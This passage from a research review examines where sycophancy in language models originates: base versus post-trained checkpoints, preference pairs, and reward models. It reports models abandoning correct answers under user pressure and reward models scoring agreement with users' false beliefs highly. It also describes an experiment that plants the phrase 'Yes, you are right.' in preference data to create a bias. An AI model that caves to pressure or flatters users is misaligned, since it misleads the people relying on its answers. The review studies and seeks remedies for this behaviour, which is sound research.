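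The evidence on base models comes from only three models, fewer than the number of lineages, because Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 share a base model and the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The three also gave in more often on one dataset whose questions have just two options.

Models gave in much more often when the user named another answer. When "I think the answer is B" came after the model's answer, post-trained models switched to the wrong option on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12–52% when it came before the question. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every post-training stage. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its own, fewer than its base model did.

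The Llama base model also changed its answer on about half of the questions, no matter how firm its original answer was. The claim that post-training introduces capitulation is therefore well supported when the user only objects, but much less so when the user names another answer.

### Which stage is responsible

Capitulation changed in opposite directions after SFT in the two lineages with public intermediate checkpoints. It rose at every later stage in OLMo 2, while in Tülu 3 it was highest after SFT and DPO reduced it.

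Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, offer a good explanation for such differences. They challenged 1,000 correct MMLU answers with 11 objections. Olmo 3 7B gave way 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and RLVR made little difference. Tülu 3 again became slightly less sycophantic after DPO.

The sycophancy seems to come from the models that wrote the preference pairs. In almost half of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model also gives way to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate of giving way rose to 35%, but it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Remaking Tülu 3's pairs with the same two Qwen models more than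 doubled its rate.

The pairs look harmless. Only 5.9% of chosen answers agreed with a view the user had expressed, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Removing 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs didn't reduce capitulation, so the signal must be spread thinly across the data.

### Earlier studies that disagree

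Yao and colleagues wanted to reconcile about four years of conflicting findings on where sycophancy comes from. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that RLHF didn't change this. Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models, and instruction tuning increased it. Gupta and colleagues concluded in 2026 that base models "barely cave" and that alignment tuning is responsible for sycophancy.

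Yao and colleagues argue that some of these studies measured deference and others capitulation, and that counting flips confuses influence with firmness. Their argument resolves much of the disagreement, but not all of it. Genadi and colleagues report that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned answers about half the time under a bare challenge, which was rare in the base models here. The blogger nostalgebraist also reran one of Perez's opinion tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Perez and nostalgebraist both tested opinions stated in the prompt, so the distinction between deference and capitulation can't explain why their results differ.

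### How preference pairs can create a sycophantic grader

A reward model could also learn to favour agreement from its own training data, whatever checkpoint it starts from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight bias among raters can become a large one in a policy.

Suppose that 55% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. A reward model that fits these choices scores agreement 0.20 points higher than correction, because sigmoid(0.20) is 0.55. Suppose also that the policy agrees with such users 30% of the time before PPO. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4, raising agreement to 76%. If the raters had chosen the correction 55% of the time instead, the same training would have cut agreement to 5%.

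Real answers can get more than two different scores, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general condition. Agreement increases exactly when the average of e^(score ÷ β) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. A few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to meet this condition. When optimization is weak, the condition reduces to comparing the average scores.

That gap in average scores depends on the average log odds that raters prefer agreement, not on the number of pairs in which they prefer it. If raters prefer agreement 55% of the time in nine types of comparison but 5% of the time in a tenth type, the average log odds are about −0.11 and the reward model scores correction higher on average.

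In this account, the bias comes from the preference pairs, not from the reward model's starting checkpoint. The proofs assume unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores, so training would erase anything the model inherited. A real reward model has limited data and could keep some of its checkpoint's preferences, but the proofs don't cover that case.

Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 128 answers to each prompt in which a user was wrong, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the mistake. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling then made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

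### How strongly people reward agreement

The preference data may be less biased than this explanation requires. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the agreeableness of answers in three human preference datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries.

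Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right, and rewarding that isn't sycophancy. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Reward models trained on these two datasets could therefore learn opposite lessons.

The effect of optimizing against a reward model also varies. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained a policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. The policy gave more flattering feedback and agreed more often with users' wrong answers, but how often it repeated users' mistakes showed no clear trend. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman found that best-of-N sampling with the reward model Starling-RM made feedback less sycophantic. They suggest this may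 be because its preference data were entirely synthetic, though the model that produced the data was somewhat sycophantic.

Prompted judges can also pick up the bias from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on the judge's scores. The trained model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the rubrics emphasized these values and 36.9% when they emphasized the opposite values. The 3-point gap is small given how the values were selected, but it arose without any change to the judge's weights.

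### Tests of user agreement in reward models

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy directly in the same five reward models they examined for length and style. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggestion to the user's message. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model preferred the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
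|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork V2, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork V2, from Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Malik and colleagues', from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

An ideal grader would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. All five score far from 0 in the first, so graders can be sycophantic.

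The two reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differ by 27.5 points when the user is wrong. Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter models, which started from different families but had the same preference training, differ by only 7.1 points. This suggests that preference training matters more than the starting checkpoint, as it seemed to for verbosity. The sample is tiny, though, and Fein and colleagues didn't measure how sycophantic the starting checkpoints were.

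These percentages are flip rates, so they have the problem that Yao and colleagues identified. Skywork's smallest model may flip more because it barely preferred the right answers to begin with. Researchers could check this easily, because a difference between two reward scores is already a log odds. Firmness would be the right answer's lead over the wrong one without the suggestion, and push would be how much the suggestion reduced that lead.

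Some of the flips may not come from agreement with the user. Skywork's Llama-based model ranked the answers correctly on all its test questions without a suggestion, but preferred the right answer only 89.3% of the time when the user suggested that answer, so the extra text must have disturbed its scores in some other way.

### Planting a sycophantic phrase and removing its influence

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, planted a bias in the HelpSteer3 preference data by adding "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some of the pairs. They varied how often they added it to the chosen answer rather than the rejected one. All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so any differences come from the data and the training method.

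Their debiasing method, DIR, trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier looks at the reward model's internal states for two answers and tries to detect the planted bias. The reward model minimises

preference loss + λ × estimated information about the bias in its internal states

where λ sets the strength of the correction. This pushes the reward model to rank answers using features that don't reveal the phrase. Unlike Fein and colleagues' single-direction correction, DIR can also remove more complicated patterns.

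The table shows accuracy when 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase. In the harder test, the researchers added the phrase to every rejected answer.

| Phrases on the chosen answer | Standard, ordinary test | Standard, harder test | DIR, ordinary test | DIR, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 92.2 |
| 50% | 86.3 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| 70% | 86.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

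The standard reward model learned whatever pattern was in the pairs. When the phrase was usually in rejected answers, it helped the model identify worse answers, and accuracy rose in the harder test. When the phrase was usually in chosen answers, accuracy fell to 79.7%, and DIR recovered 6.5 points.

The middle row provides a little evidence about inheritance. The phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers there, so the pairs didn't favor it, and the standard model dropped only 1 point when the phrase was added to rejected answers. If the model had inherited a strong preference for the phrase from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this training removed it. But balanced pairs also train a reward model to ignore the phrase, and Li and colleagues report no run on clean data for comparison.

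A fixed phrase is also a crude stand-in for sycophancy, because the researchers added it whether or not the user had claimed anything. DIR needs a label for the bias it is meant to remove, but real agreement can be implicit and is often correct, which also limited Fein and colleagues' simpler correction.

Other remedies change the reward during policy training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example with the 55% preference, a penalty of 0.20 would hold agreement at 30%. They didn't test the penalty, which requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and falsehood. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argue that a single score can't distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring evidence. They replaced it with five rewards, including one for resisting pressure and one for factual correctness, and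 report less sycophancy across five models.

### What a grader could inherit

A reward model could plausibly inherit sycophancy from the checkpoint it is trained from, because value preferences can survive reward model training. No published experiment seems to have tested this by training matched reward models from more and less sycophantic checkpoints.

A grader that reads one finished conversation could defer to the user's claim. The claim is in the text the grader reads, as it was in the prompts Yao and colleagues used, and could raise the score of any answer that repeats it. Starting from a base model instead of a chat model wouldn't avoid this problem, because base models already defer to claims, but it might reduce the problem in families where post-training strengthens deference.

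A grader doesn't capitulate as a chat model does, because it hasn't given an answer and nobody is objecting to its verdict, but it could still reward capitulation in the conversations it grades. If the assistant ends a conversation by abandoning a correct answer, a reward model built from a chat model that often gives in might score that ending highly. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement slightly more often after an "Are you sure?" objection, but they didn't compare reward models built from different starting checkpoints. A prompted judge can itself capitulate if someone disputes its verdict and asks again, so developers should use the first verdict or ask again in a new conversation.

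The easiest way to test whether reward models inherit sycophancy would require no new training, because Malik and colleagues have already built reward models from seven of the 13 checkpoints that Yao and colleagues measured. Researchers could give these reward models conversations in which the assistant either keeps or abandons a correct answer, and check whether the ones built from more sycophantic checkpoints give higher scores when the assistant abandons it.

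Those checkpoints differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would use DPO to make two versions of one SFT model, as Blank and colleagues did, and then train a reward model from each on the same pairs. Their most extreme versions, at 35% and 0.6%, wouldn't be ideal, because swapping the labels also trained one of them to imitate a much weaker model. Two versions with similar accuracy but different rates of capitulation would give a fairer comparison.

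## What research on sequential training predicts

Reward model training is a form of sequential training, in which a network learns one task and then another. Researchers have studied sequential training for decades, mostly on tasks other than preference scoring. Their work can't settle whether chat models make better starting checkpoints than base models. But it suggests several explanations for the gaps between checkpoints, each of which predicts a different pattern as the amount of preference data grows.

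### Four effects of an earlier stage

Suppose a developer trains two reward models on the same preference pairs, one from a base model and one from an instruction-tuned version of it. Instruction tuning may have taught the second model useful features, such as an internal signal for whether an answer obeys a word limit. It may have overwritten features from pretraining, such as knowledge of a rare programming language. It may have made the weights harder to adapt, a problem called loss of plasticity. Or it may only have moved the weights in a direction that reward model training would have moved them anyway, which shortens that training.

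| Effect of instruction tuning | With few preference pairs | With many preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adds useful features | Tuned start is ahead | Lead shrinks if the pairs teach the same features |
| Overwrites old features | Tuned start is behind where those features matter | Gap closes only on prompts like those in the pairs |
| Makes weights harder to adapt | Little difference | Tuned start falls further behind |
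| Speeds up learning | Tuned start is ahead | Lead disappears |

Useful features and faster learning are hard to tell apart because more pairs usually mean more updates too. Extra passes through the same pairs would help distinguish them, since a reward model that only needed more updates would catch up, while one that lacked a feature would need new examples. Real tuning probably has several of these effects at once, and they could partly cancel out in an average score.

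### An early stage built for graders

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence of useful features. The researchers added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and the final training of a grader. They trained the models on millions of pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using votes or reverted vandalism to determine which text was better. They then trained the models on small datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics.

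With 500 final training pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but smaller models didn't seem to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. One would expect this if the models learned features in the extra stage that they could also learn from the final pairs. Askell and colleagues report that the stage also often raised the models' best accuracy, so it probably did more than save time.

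The form of the early training mattered. A ranked pair says that answer A is better than answer B. Askell and colleagues also tried splitting each ranked pair into two simpler comparisons:

A labelled "good" beats A labelled "bad"

B labelled "bad" beats B labelled "good"

After pretraining on these binary comparisons, the final graders were 5% more accurate with 500 pairs and 2% more accurate with 5,000 than after pretraining on rankings. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained on rankings learns a rigid order, which it has to "unscramble" if the final task ranks answers differently. An experiment with synthetic data supported this explanation. The results show that one round of preference training can interfere with the next, although this isn't negative transfer in the strict sense, because rankings were compared with a better kind of early training and not with none.

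DPO also teaches a model to rank answers, so a reward model built from a DPO checkpoint might have to unlearn some of that ranking. That would fit the two comparisons of Tülu 3 checkpoints, in which reward models built from the DPO checkpoint did worse than those built from the SFT checkpoint only when there were few preference pairs. However, DPO expresses its ranking through word probabilities, and reward model training discards the layer that produces them, so less of the old ranking may carry over.

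Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, looked for intermediate tasks that help a model learn a later one. They trained RoBERTa, a model pretrained to fill in hidden words, on one task and then another. Intermediate tasks that required complex reasoning tended to help most. Final performance also correlated strongly with how well the model still did on tests resembling its pretraining, so some intermediate tasks may have looked unhelpful mainly because they made the model forget some of what it learned in pretraining.

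### What SFT overwrites and reinforcement learning keeps

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting after SFT and after reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, varying the settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test. Scores barely changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after SFT.

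The amount of forgetting depended on how far a model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence:

distance = average of log(probability under the original model ÷ probability under the tuned model)

where the average is over the original model's answers to the new prompts. To study the relationship cheaply, they pretrained a small network to recognize digits and clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit.

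Suppose the network originally labels 60% of pictures of a 4 as 4, 20% as 2 and 20% as 7. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it might raise 4 to 72% and 2 to 24%. SFT needs specific labels, and if those happen to favour 2, it might raise 2 to 90% and cut 4 to 6%. Both networks are right 96% of the time, but the distance from the original network is 0.18 after reinforcement learning and 1.40 after SFT.

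Distance explained 96% of the variation in how much this small network forgot about clothing, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so SFT itself wasn't the cause of the forgetting.

If the same holds for chatbots, most of the overwriting in post-training should happen during SFT, and RLVR should add little. This is consistent with the larger checkpoint comparison, where RLVR made no detectable difference. DPO's effect is harder to predict, because the protection comes from training on answers the model has just written, and DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs.

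Forgetting may also harm a reward model less than a chatbot. These benchmarks measure a model's outputs. A model that stops giving a correct answer may still represent it internally, and a new scoring layer could learn to use that representation.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the small sets of internal directions associated with repetitive text and with sycophancy through post-training. SFT moved these directions substantially, while training on rewards mostly left them in place and changed how often or how strongly the model used them. If the same is true of the features that a grader needs, the choice of SFT data should affect a reward model more than later reinforcement learning does. However, the evidence for this prediction is narrow because it covers only two behaviours, both unwanted.

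### The size of the training steps

Two checkpoints that have learned the same SFT data equally well can still differ in how much they have forgotten. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tuned four one-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates. At the same SFT loss, checkpoints trained at higher learning rates had forgotten more, and their internal features had rotated further from the base model's.

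They explain this by examining a single update. The features rotate in proportion to the step's length, but each further increase in length lowers the loss by less. Half a step therefore gives more than half the loss reduction for half the rotation, so small steps can reach the same loss with less damage.

The SFT learning rate can also affect a later preference stage. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, trained models with SFT and then DPO, and found that lowering the learning rate during SFT improved the models after DPO. In the largest reported gain, the win rate rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. They argue that ordinary SFT needs the lower rate because its loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point.

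This result is closer to reward modelling than the forgetting experiments are, since DPO uses the same pairwise loss. But it still measures how well the final model writes, and the gain could come from starting with a model that writes better. Checkpoints described as "after SFT" may differ quite a lot as starting points for reward models, but no published study seems to have tested this by varying the SFT learning rate and then training reward models from the results. The experiment would take little compute.

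### When longer pretraining makes tuning worse

More of the same kind of training can also make a model a worse starting point. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining and tuned each on the same instruction data. Before tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after tuning it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It then performed about as well as a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

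Longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive to any later change, including random noise. Springer and colleagues prove this for a simple two-layer linear network that learns strong features first and weak ones later. When the network learns one more feature of strength s and someone then adds noise to its weights,

change in loss ≥ (noise − s) × s

where "noise" is a number that depends on the size of the noise and the width of the network. Suppose it is 0.3. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 can lower the loss by as much as 0.10, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by at least 0.02. The weak feature is useful in itself, but it gives the noise another thing to damage.

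Lower learning rates reduce the damage, but they can also stop the model from learning the new task properly. The experiments most similar to reward modelling used a network with 30 million parameters and included three classification tasks. Even with the best learning rate for each checkpoint, very long pretraining eventually made the network worse at two of the three.

Rofin and colleagues trace the problem to the end of pretraining, when developers usually lower the learning rate. This leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss more steeply. The researchers describe such models as more plastic because they pick up new features and lose old ones more easily. So the overtrained models that Springer and colleagues call "harder to fine-tune" have weights that change too readily. Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, and the research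 Springer and colleagues review on it mostly concerns small networks and reinforcement learning.

None of this shows that post-training makes a checkpoint worse for reward modelling. Springer and colleagues lengthened pretraining and tuned once, whereas a chat model has gone through several kinds of training before it becomes a reward model. They also found no harm from longer pretraining in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only partly reassuring for reward models of this size, because Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Any harm from that longer pretraining would affect both the base model and the chat models made from it.

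### When SFT helps, hurts or only saves time

SFT before reinforcement learning can help one model family and hurt another. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers for how many short word sequences they shared with a reference answer. They report that the Llama 3.1 8B base model benefited from a first round of SFT on 50,000 examples. Qwen2.5 base models did worse with this SFT round than without it. They give no scores for this comparison.

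Chang and colleagues think that Llama's pretraining included little or no instruction data. If Qwen's included more, Qwen would have learned less from SFT, which could still have overwritten something useful. The reward model comparisons weakly support this. Outside the Ties domain, starting from the Instruct version improved accuracy about half as much for Qwen as for Llama. The two companies' post-training also differs, so the gap could have other causes.

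Another reason to expect SFT to matter less for reward models is that they read finished answers instead of writing their own. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write some decent answers before the reward can reinforce them, and SFT helps it do that. A reward model can learn from good answers that it could not have written.

Sometimes instruction tuning only saves time. Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models to answer questions in a way that suits the person asking. They report that the tuned versions learned faster and finished about 2% ahead on average. But their main results, shown here out of 100, don't support the second part:

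| Model | Trained from base | Trained from tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.7 | 59.5 |

The base version finished slightly ahead for Qwen and Mistral. Other tables in the paper list the base version of Gemma at 58.5, which would put it ahead too. The differences are small enough to call the result a draw, but either way, a head start didn't lead to a lasting advantage in this experiment.

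The task has little in common with preference scoring, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did the grading. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about any comparison that stops early. The smaller reward model comparison ran for only about 106 updates, so some of the tuned checkpoints' large lead there could be a head start that longer training would shrink.

### How a random scoring layer can distort good features

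Reward model training may damage even excellent features from post-training, because the new scoring layer usually starts with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem, and simple algebra shows how it applies to a reward model.

Let h be the list of feature values that the model computes for an answer, and w the weights of the scoring layer. The score is

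r = w · h

which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the choice people made. The pairwise loss then pushes the scoring layer and the chosen answer's features in these directions:

push on w = (1 − p) × (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

push on h(chosen) = (1 − p) × w

Training pushes the rejected answer's features in the opposite direction. The scoring layer learns from the real difference between the two answers, but the features move along w, whose direction is random at the start.

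Suppose a model has two features, accuracy and politeness. The chosen answer is one unit more accurate than the rejected one, and the two are equally polite:

| Scoring layer | Weights (accuracy, politeness) | p | Push on the chosen answer's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained | (3, 0) | 0.95 | (0.14, 0) |
| Random | (0.5, −2) | 0.62 | (0.19, −0.76) |

The push is small with the trained layer and affects only accuracy. With the random layer, it is over five times as large, and most of it makes the chosen answer look less polite, even though politeness had nothing to do with the choice.

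The scoring layer then adapts to the distorted features, so accuracy on familiar answers may not suffer. In a linear network, inputs that have nothing in common with the training data keep their original features, but the layer that scores them has adapted to the distorted ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that training the whole network can therefore do worse on unfamiliar inputs than freezing the features and training only the new layer, provided the original features were good.

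Their remedy is to train the new layer by itself first and then the whole network, which improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data in experiments with image classifiers. A reward model developer could easily do the same, or start the scoring layer's weights at zero. According to the formulas, a layer of zeros leaves the features unchanged in the first update.

Base models and chat models both need a new scoring layer, so distortion doesn't inherently favour either. But distortion can do more damage to a checkpoint with better features, so it could hide part of the benefit of instruction tuning, especially on prompts unlike the preference data.

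### Keeping the language head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested a different remedy on reward models themselves. They kept the original output layer, or language head, alongside the new scoring layer. Both layers read the same internal state, and training minimises

(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

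where α sets how much weight the second part gets. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the chosen answer. The model can't wreck the features it uses for writing without paying for it.

They trained reward models from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar datasets: HHH, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgments of chatbot answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

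| Training method | Pairs | Familiar data | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features frozen | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Language head kept | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| Features frozen | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Language head kept | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Keeping the language head helped most on unfamiliar data, as the distortion theory predicts. But freezing the features, which should have prevented any distortion, gave the worst results on every test. The chat model's features evidently needed some adjustment to score preferences well. Training the frozen version on ten times more data didn't improve its results on familiar pairs, so a new scoring layer couldn't learn the missing information.

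On RewardBench, the best version of the method for Mistral 7B Instruct with a linear scoring layer raised the score from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 pairs, and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. Much of the gain with 40,000 pairs came from the Reasoning score, which rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Label smoothing, which stops a reward model from becoming too certain but doesn't protect the features, raised the Reasoning score to 79.7. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less overfitting, which Yang and colleagues list as a second benefit of their method.

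The language head also helped when the reward models were used to choose answers and train policies. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified Feedback served as a proxy for human judgement and labelled 20,000 pairs. When reward models trained from Mistral 7B Instruct on those labels picked the best of up to 405 answers, the proxy model's score improved by about 1.5 with the language head and 0.5 without it. In PPO, policies trained with standard reward models soon got lower scores from the proxy model even as the reward they were trained on kept rising. With the language head, both scores rose together.

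This is the most relevant evidence on feature distortion, but all of these reward models started from instruction-tuned checkpoints. The features worth protecting might come from pretraining, in which case protecting them would help a base model just as much. Protecting all features can also preserve unwanted ones, since the Llama and Gemma value biases persisted in public reward models trained with a similar penalty.

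### Which pattern fits reward models

Starting from an SFT checkpoint helped much more with 6,766 preference pairs than with 350,000, which is consistent with SFT either providing useful features or speeding up learning. If tuning made the weights harder to change, tuned checkpoints would fall behind as the data grow, and there is no sign of that so far. It is harder to rule out that tuning overwrote earlier learning, which would make reward models weaker on particular subjects. The lower Reasoning scores from the later Tülu 3 checkpoints might be an example.

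A single experiment could separate most of these possibilities. Researchers would train reward models from a base model and its SFT version on, say, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 pairs. At each size they would train until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped improving, then test on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. If the SFT version led at first but the base model caught up with more passes over the same pairs, the lead would be a head start. If the base model needed more pairs to catch up, that would point to useful features in the SFT version. If the SFT version fell behind only on subjects missing from the pairs, that would point to overwriting. Repeating the runs with the language head kept would show how much of any remaining difference comes from damage during reward model training.
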